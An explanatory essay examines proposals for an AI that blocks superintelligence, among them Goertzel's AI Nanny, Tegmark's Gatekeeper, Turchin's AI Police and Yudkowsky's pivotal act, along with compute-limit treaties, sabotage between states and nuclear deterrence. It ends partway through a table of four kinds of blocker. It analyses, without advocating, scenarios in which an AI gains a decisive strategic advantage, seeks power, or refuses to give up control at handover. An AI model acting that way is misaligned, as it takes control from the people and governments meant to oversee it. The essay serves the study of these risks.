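# Whether an AI able to block superintelligence would gain control over the future

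## What is an AI that blocks superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Some writers who fear that people could not control one have proposed or imagined first building a different AI, strong enough to stop anybody from creating a superintelligence, either permanently or until people know how to do it safely. Their names for it include AI Nanny, Gatekeeper and AI Police. Here, the term "blocking AI" covers all of these, whether the AI acts on its own or on the orders of its operators (the people, company, state or group of states that direct it).

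An AI that can stop every rival project in the world looks like protection, but somebody still has to decide when the ban ends and who may build what afterwards, and it is not obvious who. As of December 2026 nobody has built a blocking AI, so readers have to judge the proposals mostly by argument. Evidence can answer the narrower question of what today's models can do and how well they keep to limits.

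### Superintelligence, decisive advantage and the singleton

There is no agreed threshold for superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he knows of no standard definition. He defined it as AI that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. The physicist Max Tegmark uses a less demanding definition in *Life 3.0*, general intelligence far beyond the human level. He distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any cognitive task at least as well as people can. A blocking AI has to enforce some threshold, and at least one of the proposed blockers may itself be above it.

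A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI, and might then set up a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his account, it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

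The term "singleton" implies one final authority but very little about how much that authority intervenes. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue conflicting aims. A superintelligent machine could be one while remaining almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but he points out that a bad one would lack the usual correctives, because no neighbouring state could overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. With good enough surveillance it might also last forever, which would be an extreme case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is extremely hard to reverse.

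Bostrom also remarks that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up. Such an agency would be blocking others to preserve its dominance, whereas most proposals for a blocking AI seek enough dominance to make blocking possible. A blocking AI would need something close to the first of Bostrom's two powers, but it is much less clear whether it would also have the second.

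### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would hold back the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI carries technology beyond human prediction, while people work out what kind of Singularity they want. He argued from five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more and more damage with less and less money and skill.
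3. Humans will become less and less able to watch for this and prevent it.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long halt to new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the last a value judgement and the others likely but uncertain.

He describes the Nanny as "mildly superhuman", meaning roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have powerful worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, and control a massive force of robots, with links to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its mandate (the task, limits and end date that a blocking AI receives from its builders) includes strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or taking any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in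 advance. The Nanny should help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it has misread its instructions. It should also prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. This last requirement is the one that would block superintelligence, but it also covers any other technology that might weaken the Nanny.

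Goertzel requires the Nanny to give up "control of the world" within 200 years to an AI more intelligent than itself, which implies that the Nanny controls the world until then. At the handover, the point at which a blocking AI or its operators should give up their power, control passes to another AI and does not return to human governments. Goertzel compares the arrangement to a nanny who watches over children while they grow up and then leaves, but the comparison leaves out the AI that takes over.

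He admits that the 200-year figure is arbitrary. If the hard problems are still unsolved when the time runs out, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, or give it a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. If people solve the problems after 20 years, they would have to wait the remaining 180, which he thinks is tolerable because life under a working Nanny would be pleasant. He says only "Oops" about the possibility that someone finds a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody can undo the mistake.

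Goertzel writes that installing a Nanny would take either one party asserting its power without permission, or far more cooperation among the most powerful governments than existed at the time. The developers might secretly add an override that made the Nanny obey only them. Goertzel replies that they would have good reason not to, since others who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would make an override less likely. The Nanny might also seek power for itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power as instrumental goals, which help them achieve their other goals. Goertzel answers that this applies to an AI competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. His answer assumes that the Nanny is already dominant, so it doesn't address the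 period when the Nanny is still gaining that position.

The best-known technical objection is that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably serves human values. *Nanny AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, attributes this view to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Goertzel had rejected a stronger claim, that a Nanny would be *harder* to build than a self-improving AI that keeps its friendly goals. He is probably right, because keeping goals fixed through radical self-modification is an extra difficulty that the Nanny avoids. But the weaker objection still holds. To obey the inhibition about majority opposition, for instance, the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of, which is already a large part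 of the problem of human values.

In a journal paper the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel (2012) no longer insisted that the delay must end. He allowed for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever as well as one that only delays it.

### Tegmark's Gatekeeper and "1984"

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes twelve futures for humanity after advanced AI, summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). In two of them, a power that stays in charge deliberately blocks superintelligence.

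In the Gatekeeper scenario, someone builds a superintelligence and gives it the goal of interfering as little as necessary to prevent a second one. Unlike Goertzel's Nanny, it has no programme to cure disease or end scarcity. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere and some people have merged with machines, yet technological progress is "forever stymied". A narrow goal can have enormous side effects if a great deal of other progress depends on what it forbids.

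The "1984" scenario has a similar outcome, but a human-led surveillance state, rather than a machine, permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. Conn's summary states explicitly that an AI does not curtail the research. The state would count as the operator of a blocking AI only if it relied on AI for surveillance, rather than on informers and police files, but people would hold the power in either case.

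### Turchin's narrow AI nanny

*Narrow AI Nanny*, a manuscript from about 2018 by the futurist Alexey Turchin, sets out a plan for something close to such a state. Turchin assumes that nobody knows how to make a safe self-improving superintelligence, and he objects that Goertzel's Nanny is superintelligent and therefore hard to control. The objection is fair, since that Nanny would be to us as we are to apes. Turchin would instead use narrow AI, meaning systems that outperform people in particular fields, often because they have access to vast amounts of data, but that lack general intelligence.

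The first step is for a nuclear superpower to gain a decisive strategic advantage through such systems. Turchin expects this to happen inside an intelligence service, most probably the US National Security Agency or a Chinese equivalent, because such agencies already have the money, data and secrecy. The advantage might consist of locating all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, planting cyberweapons in its command systems, or making cheaper and deadlier missiles. It must also be *knowable*, because a state that is unsure of its lead may not dare to act. Turchin's example is the late 1940s, when the United States had nuclear superiority but vague Soviet claims made that lead uncertain. Superior intelligence-gathering solves this problem by revealing what everyone else has. Turchin thinks any such lead would be temporary, perhaps lasting no more than a year.

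The second step is worldwide "AI Police". The winning state monitors every research centre capable of dangerous work and uses predictive systems to identify suspicious people and companies. He says intelligence agencies already do this, but the new system would have no blind spots, though he worries in particular about one at the centre of the system itself. With the police in place, the state either bans advanced AI research or lets it advance slowly along some safe path.

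Turchin calls this the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but "not what we recommend". The plan amounts to starting a war against the whole world, and a state that overestimated its lead could set off a world war. He also expects that anyone who attempted a takeover would more likely have nationalistic or sectarian aims than a concern for AI safety. He borrows from the researcher Kaj Sotala a distinction between a *major* strategic advantage, which narrow AI might provide, and a *decisive* one, which is overwhelmingly stronger and requires superintelligence. He concedes that most of what he describes is the major kind, but calls it decisive throughout. The distinction matters because, by his own account, a smaller advantage makes the attempt riskier and more violent.

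### The pivotal act

The main term in discussions of blocking is now "pivotal act", which did not originally mean blocking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defined it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. His definition appears in *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that hosted much early writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). "Pivotal" at first covered disasters too, but in late 2021 the entry changed to match how researchers were using the word, for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

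Yudkowsky made "pivotal act" a "guarded" term because he expected people to stretch it to cover whatever they were already working on. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, would not qualify because neither would solve the alignment problem. In his main worked example, an AI with limited abilities scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment each calendar day. This does not involve stopping anyone, but his list of candidates also includes a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily".

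He also compares the future to a deck of cards that keeps being dealt until an ace, which stands for a superintelligence, turns up. He writes that a joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would be hugely significant, but not necessarily good. So a permanent block on superintelligence could work and still not be a pivotal act.

The narrower meaning became the usual one anyway, partly through Yudkowsky's own writing. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) describes a pivotal act "that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI", and his standard example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required, to argue that no weak act would be enough. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, by a reader, explains the term as preventing further AGIs from coming into existence. Andrew Critch,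 a researcher who opposes the plan, describes it in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* as an AGI team using safe AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects.

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) objects that people had begun to apply the term to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to turn the extra years into a good long-term outcome. Another wanted to drop the term, arguing that complex systems such as nuclear power plants become safe through many layers of protection and seldom through one heroic intervention. It is clearest to keep "pivotal act" for Yudkowsky's broad sense and to treat blocking as one candidate.

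### Agent or tool, temporary or permanent

These designs differ most in who makes the decisions. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) borrow Daniel Dewey's distinction between a sovereign AI, which acts independently on a global scale, and an AI-empowered project, in which people use AI to gain their advantage. A sovereign AI is an agent with its own goals, while the AI in an AI-empowered project is a tool for its operators. Goertzel's Nanny and Tegmark's Gatekeeper are agents. Turchin's AI Police are a tool, as any AI serving the "1984" state would be. Yudkowsky's limited AI is closer to a tool because it is meant to carry out a task for its operators, though it might be far more capable than anything in Turchin's plan.

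If the blocker is a tool, the risk comes from its operators and whoever can replace them. If it is an agent, the risk depends on its mandate and how the AI interprets it, and its makers may have no say after launch. But a secret override of the sort Goertzel discusses would turn his agent into the developers' tool without any outward sign. Even an independent agent that follows its instructions extends its builders' influence, for two centuries in the Nanny's case.

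The designs also differ over when the blocking stops. It can end on a fixed date, end when the world meets some condition, or never end. A date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether anyone has solved the problem, which is how Goertzel arrives at his 180 years of waiting. A condition such as "until people can build superintelligence safely" fits the purpose better, but somebody has to judge when it has been met, and that judge holds much of the power that the handover is supposed to end. A permanent ban like the Gatekeeper's has no handover and leaves the decision about superintelligence to whoever launches the system. A temporary ban can become permanent in effect if those in charge keep renewing it, and Goertzel's suggestion of relaunching the Nanny sets no limit on renewals.

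## What would it take to stop everyone else?

To stop everyone else from building superintelligence, a blocker has to detect the projects that might produce it, judge which of them to forbid, stop those, and keep doing this for as long as the ban lasts. It has to do all four well, since one successful project anywhere would mean the ban had failed.

Goertzel and Tegmark largely left the AI to work out the practical details. The fullest account of what this would involve comes from people who want governments to do it by treaty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide on demand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a treaty led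 by the United States and China. Both proposals come from MIRI and rely on inspectors, cameras and intelligence services rather than a powerful AI, but a blocking AI would have to watch and control much the same things.

### Detecting projects

Training a leading model currently takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power, so chips are the easiest thing to track. Scher and colleagues measure the size of a cluster by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. A site with more than 100,000 is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They still propose a limit of 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on their territory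 and move it into declared, monitored facilities.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. China is starting to build a separate supply chain, but for now a blocker could watch a small number of factories and track each chip from there to its data centre.

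That does nothing about the chips people already own. Scher and colleagues would look for these through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, informants and, where they suspect smuggling, the police. The danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the world total, so the researchers reject the idea that the old stock will soon stop mattering as new chips outnumber it.

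A blocker would also have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, perhaps only hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work. They suggest interviewing these researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. In the wider field, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project, but Scher and colleagues concede that it might miss a few researchers trying out a new approach on ordinary computers.

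### Judging which projects to forbid

For legal purposes, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can check a project against that definition until the AI exists, by which time it is too late. The authors would prefer to set limits according to what an AI can do, but no one can confidently predict this before training. They fall back on the amount of computation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

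- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need written approval beforehand from both American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.
- For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, further training above 10²³ operations is illegal.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not practically reach the forbidden level.

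The top limit was already below the state of the art in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. Anyone can download many of these models, and no authority can recall them. The separate limit on further training exists because governments can at least try to prevent large modifications.

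Computation is a proxy for capability, so if the treaty limited only computation, researchers could still make AI more capable by finding better algorithms. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, and faster chips. It exempts work on particular applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis. Somebody has to decide where an application ends and general capability begins, and how often an AI would get this wrong is a separate question. In the draft, a technical body decides, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. Its director can change the limits at once in an emergency, but only for thirty days.

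Checking what people run is harder than checking what they train. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that leave the chips useful for little except running existing models. But running existing models becomes dangerous too if they can do AI research. AI has advanced a lot since August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought that models were not obviously capable of this. They warned that monitoring might become much more expensive, or impossible, once models were.

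### Stopping them, and keeping them stopped

If the project's own government cooperates, stopping the project is simple. Inspectors order a halt, and if they can't verify what the chips are doing, someone turns the chips off. The draft treaty also allows for chips that its governing council could disable remotely. If the government doesn't cooperate, the treaty's members would start with export controls and sanctions, and could then use unspecified "other means" to disrupt the work.

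The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent, but it is only partly encouraging. It has 191 parties and gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four exceptions is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues say that a ban on superintelligence can't allow even one.

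A ban would also have to last, possibly for decades, because Scher and colleagues think solving the alignment problem could take that long. Meanwhile, chip factories would keep working and existing chips would remain in their data centres. A state that decided to break the treaty might then need very little time to build a superintelligence, leaving other states equally little time to react. Destroying the chips and their supply chain could lengthen this "breakout time" to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the chips have many good uses and because they believe monitoring can work. A blocker that trusted its monitoring less would have reason to destroy the chips and their supply chain.

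### Why the task grows

Better algorithms let developers train the same model with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on training operations gets weaker every year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The same model will take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations next year. After about 6.3 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 3), efficiency will have improved a thousandfold, and the model will take 10²⁴. A blocker that began with a limit just under 10²⁷ would have to lower it to just under 10²⁴ by then to keep stopping that model.

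The number of chips needed falls at the same rate if the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same. A project that needs 100,000 H100s today is hard to hide, but after 6.3 years it would need only 100 and would be hard to find. The limit of 16 chips would weaken sooner, because after two and a half years a single chip could do what 16 do now.

The threefold rate is an estimate of the historical trend that Ho and colleagues made in 2024. The current rate may be quite different, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it:

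| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁷ operations become 10²⁴ | Years until one chip can replace 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 times | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed limit obsolete within a decade, but Scher and colleagues want a ban that could hold for several decades. In 2025, they believed their own limits would be enough if governments adopted them immediately. If efficiency has tripled since then, the equivalent limit today is about 3 × 10²³.

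Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A jump like this could come with little warning, leaving a blocker less time to adjust than a steady decline would. A quite different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

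The blocker seems to have only two ways to keep up. It can let research continue and monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes, or it can restrict the research. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and are certain that nobody should, so they choose to restrict research. If that worked, it would slow the shift to smaller computers, but it requires control over what people study and publish. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow. Either way, the blocker has to govern much more than a few large data centres.

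### Is an AI that is safe too weak to do this?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no AI could stop everyone else from building superintelligence and still be safe merely because it is weak. GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one can. If every powerful actor held back, that would only delay the danger, because weaker actors would eventually reach the same capability. Building a harmless AI and stopping there would not remove the danger either, since a less careful competitor may finish a dangerous one six months later.

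The developer needs an AI that can stop competitors who are at roughly the same level and don't want to be stopped. If people could already think of a way to do this, they could use it now without the AI. The AI must therefore be able to do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves. Yudkowsky concludes that such a system cannot be "passively safe", as a weak one is. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents this. Its makers also can't rehearse a task like burning the world's GPUs through a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice the first one.

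He adds that many people have looked for a "pivotal weak act", an action modest enough to be safe but strong enough to stop everyone else, and that nobody has found one.

The argument is persuasive for a company acting alone. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes this passage and agrees with it, but he concludes that many states and companies should do parts of the work separately, since no single actor can safely do something so large. His example is an "AI immune system" of better-secured networks and devices that could physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the idea sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

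One step in Yudkowsky's argument looks doubtful for states, though. He assumes that those who want to stop the others can't already do so, because the others are about as strong as they are. That is true between AI companies, but not between an AI company and the American and Chinese governments. Governments can already inspect buildings, seize property, control exports and put people in prison. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by those two countries could use powers of this kind to hold back superintelligence without any advanced AI, but that the political will is lacking. Both positions come from MIRI, and they are compatible. If governments cooperate, nobody needs a dangerous AI to do the blocking, but if they don't, the blocker has to overpower at least some of them, and Yudkowsky's argument applies again.

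His own example also falls short of a lasting block. If an AI burned every GPU in the world, the factories would still be there, and if it destroyed those too, people would eventually rebuild them. In the meantime, developers might train on other kinds of processor or design new chips that the AI failed to recognise as GPUs. Most governments would regard whoever did it as an enemy and would try to seize or destroy the AI. To prevent new GPUs for as long as the ban lasted, the blocker would have to monitor chip production worldwide and protect itself from every army that objected.

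### Nuclear-armed states

A state with nuclear weapons can refuse inspections and threaten a nuclear strike on anyone who tries to impose them. If it also has its own chips and researchers, it is the hardest case for any blocker.

Some strategists think that the major powers would block each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it will sabotage the project before the rival can finish. Every major power can reason this way and knows that the others can too, so none should dare to bid for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured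 destruction" that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. They believe it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers.

Their case rests on sabotage being fairly easy. They describe a series of escalating measures, from spying to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally missile strikes and wider war. They doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies, hackers and threats against other targets would remain. For the same reasons, they advise against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since satellites could easily spot it and China would act against it.

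To outsiders, a project to build an AI that can shut down every other project looks exactly like a bid for monopoly, and in an important sense it is one. The builders could promise to limit the AI's mandate, but rivals would struggle to check that promise, and the builders could easily drop it later. If major powers would sabotage any rival's bid for monopoly, the builders should expect sabotage long before their AI is ready, unless the other major powers have agreed to the project or don't know about it.

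Barnett and Scher note that MAIM is stable only while states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. States can probably do both now, when leading models need many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security at the projects would also have to stay good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign governments. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

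Sabotage is also temporary, because a developer whose training run is attacked can repair the damage, restore a backup and improve security. A blocker that relied on hacking would have to find every project and keep attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point raises the problem of knowing when to act. In 1949 American and British aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials in Washington still didn't want to believe it had happened. Superintelligence would leave no such trace, so a government might strike too late or attack a project that was no threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the superpowers took decades to develop ways to manage nuclear crises, and have nothing comparable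 yet for AI more advanced than people.

### Could AI overcome a nuclear deterrent?

A blocker that couldn't persuade a nuclear power, and couldn't rely on sabotage, would need a decisive strategic advantage over it. Pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that such an advantage would have to break at least one of the assumptions behind nuclear deterrence. These are that the victim's leaders are able and willing to order retaliation, that enough of their weapons survive the first attack, and that the retaliation does the attacker unacceptable harm. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that superintelligence would bring military dominance only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to make a credible threat of retaliation.

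Hendrycks and colleagues list ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. It might make the oceans "transparent", so nuclear submarines could no longer hide, or find every mobile missile launcher on land. It might also make missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first attack. They distinguish these capabilities from weapons that would give only "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure but leaves its missiles working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the danger begins before any of this works reliably. Once destroying nuclear weapons in a surprise attack becomes more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume that its own are less secure.

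Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, accept that a state whose AI defeated nuclear deterrence could have unrivalled power to coerce others. But in their interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they argue that AI probably won't defeat it. The arithmetic of a first strike supports this view. Against an opponent with 300 warheads, an attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave 15, and one can destroy much of a city. An attacker would need near-perfect success against submarines, launchers and command systems all at once, in an operation that nobody can fully rehearse.

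The opponent would also have AI. The Modern War Institute essay describes a long contest between those who hide nuclear forces and those who look for them, and predicts that AI will help both. Better sensors might detect a submarine's faint wake, but swarms of underwater drones could imitate its signature and fake images could corrupt the searcher's data. Any lead might be brief and hard to measure. Turchin worried about a leading state being unsure of its advantage, because he thought it would need to *know* it was ahead before it dared to act.

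Those who take the opposite view mostly base it on how quickly one country could pull ahead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that weapons technology has so far advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its ability to retaliate, and that AI could change this by putting one country years or decades ahead in military research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that a small lead might grow rapidly once AI automates AI research, and that the leader could then use it to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, widening the lead further. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large enough lead could undermine deterrence. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he explains that a disarming attack would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's silos,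 mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, and suggests that AI-assisted research could make this practical.

The two sides disagree partly because they are considering leads of different sizes. The sceptics are most convincing about a lead of a few months between countries that both have advanced AI. Their opponents are considering a lead equal to decades of ordinary research, which might break deterrence but which nobody has yet had. Pimpale himself thinks a decisive advantage is less likely if AI improves over months or years than if it leaps ahead in days, and that current methods suggest slower improvement. A blocker that planned to disarm a nuclear power would be relying on the larger lead.

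To stop a determined nuclear power from building superintelligence for decades against its will, an AI would probably need something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Sabotage can delay such a state, perhaps many times, and might not require disarming it. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, states can sabotage a nuclear rival's AI projects without starting a nuclear war, and an AI could do so too. But a government that tolerates one act of sabotage, and expects to be able to reply in kind, may not tolerate a permanent ban that someone else enforces. It would have strong reasons to hide its chips, strengthen its defences and threaten a military response to the next attack.

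Even leaders who had such an advantage might not use it. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons it could deliver, and it knew the Soviet Union was catching up. Senior officers called for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, Pimpale writes, and President Eisenhower was appalled at the number of people it would kill. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again held back. Both cases suggest that governments are reluctant to start a war to preserve a lead, even when they believe a great deal depends on it. The cases are weaker evidence about covert sabotage, which costs far less and which a government can deny.

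Pimpale counts this reluctance as a limit on power. In his definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and the "plausible political will" to use its weapons. A blocking AI used as a tool by its operators would face that limit, because they would have to give the order. An AI that acted on its own would not need an order, and whether it held back would depend on the mandate its makers had given it.

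## Is the power to block the same as control over the future?

A veto lets its holder prevent something, but not choose what happens in its place. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can stop a substantive resolution alone, but it needs at least eight other votes to pass one. A blocking AI might have similarly limited power, able to stop anybody from building superintelligence but with no say over how people live, who governs them or what they build instead.

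*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". By this definition, the ability to block superintelligence and control over the future are both forms of power. The paper calls a concentration of power extreme if AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A permanent blocker's power might well be irreversible. It is less clear that it would severely disempower most people, who would lose the option of superintelligence but might keep everything else. It is fair to say that the blocker controls the future if it can choose between many different long-run outcomes and make its choice last.

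### How a veto can turn into direction

A ban leaves several decisions to whoever enforces it, and each of them gives the enforcer some influence over what happens instead.

A blocker would have to decide who is exempt. It probably needs advanced AI itself, so it would start by exempting its own. It may also have to decide which hospitals, laboratories and armies can use systems close to the limit. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, mid-sized training runs need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, which gives those two governments a say over other countries' AI that no other country has over theirs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, since it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. None of the five gained control of the world that way, but they had each other to contend with. A lone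 blocker could demand concessions in return for exemptions. A country that wanted permission to train a medical model might have to accept a trade deal or a military base, and the more valuable the AI, the more the blocker could demand.

A blocker would also decide when the ban ends. It could influence who reaches superintelligence first by waiting until a favoured project was ready and its rivals had fallen behind. Calling the ban temporary wouldn't guarantee that it ended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums into those that soon ended, such as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, and those that became lasting law. Its examples of the lasting kind include bans on human cloning and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which a treaty made permanent in 1963. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, and nobody could have forced it to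 stop. An effective blocker, by contrast, could keep a ban going long after most people wanted it to end.

If the ban ends and the first superintelligence soon gets too far ahead for anyone to catch, whoever chose its values will have decided more about the future than the blocker did during the whole ban. A blocker with no right to design that superintelligence could still reject one candidate after another until somebody offered the one it wanted. This would give it less control than designing the superintelligence itself, because it could only choose from what others proposed, but developers who knew its preferences would have good reason to satisfy them. The blocker would not gain this control if it had to accept a superintelligence that other people chose, or if several emerged together and none dominated.

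The means of enforcement can also serve other purposes. A system that finds secret data centres through electricity use, sales records and informants could find an opposition party's printing press in much the same way. Even a power limited to chips would be considerable, since the ability to switch off any country's data centres is a threat to its banks and hospitals. Aaron Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* considers destroying the infrastructure of states that violate a treaty. *Deconfusing Pauses* expects a permanent moratorium to need much stronger enforcement than international law now allows, against private actors as well as states, and probably with help from narrow AI. The institution in charge would have legal authority to use these powers only in one narrow area, but its equipment would still work outside that area.

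The power to block superintelligence doesn't automatically bring control over the future. The founders could fix the exemptions, the end date and how the successor is chosen in advance, though the blocker could not then correct their mistakes. How far its enforcement powers reach depends on how much resistance the ban meets. If holding back a nuclear-armed state for decades takes something close to a decisive strategic advantage, a blocker that can do it also has the means to direct much else.

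### Four kinds of blocker

The answer therefore depends mainly on how wide the AI's enforcement powers are and how long they last. In the table, narrow powers cover only chips, data centres and AI research, while wide powers include general surveillance and enough force to defeat armies.

| Powers and duration | Who decides what | Is it "control over the future"? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, temporary | The blocker decides which AI projects must wait. Governments and citizens decide the rest. | No, unless the blocker also chooses who builds superintelligence first. |
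| Narrow, permanent | The founders decide once that there will be no superintelligence. Later generations decide everything else within that limit. | Partly. It settles one very large question and leaves the others open. |
| Wide, temporary | The blocker can overrule anyone until the handover. After that, its successor can. | Yes while it lasts, and afterwards too if the blocker picks the successor or refuses to go. |
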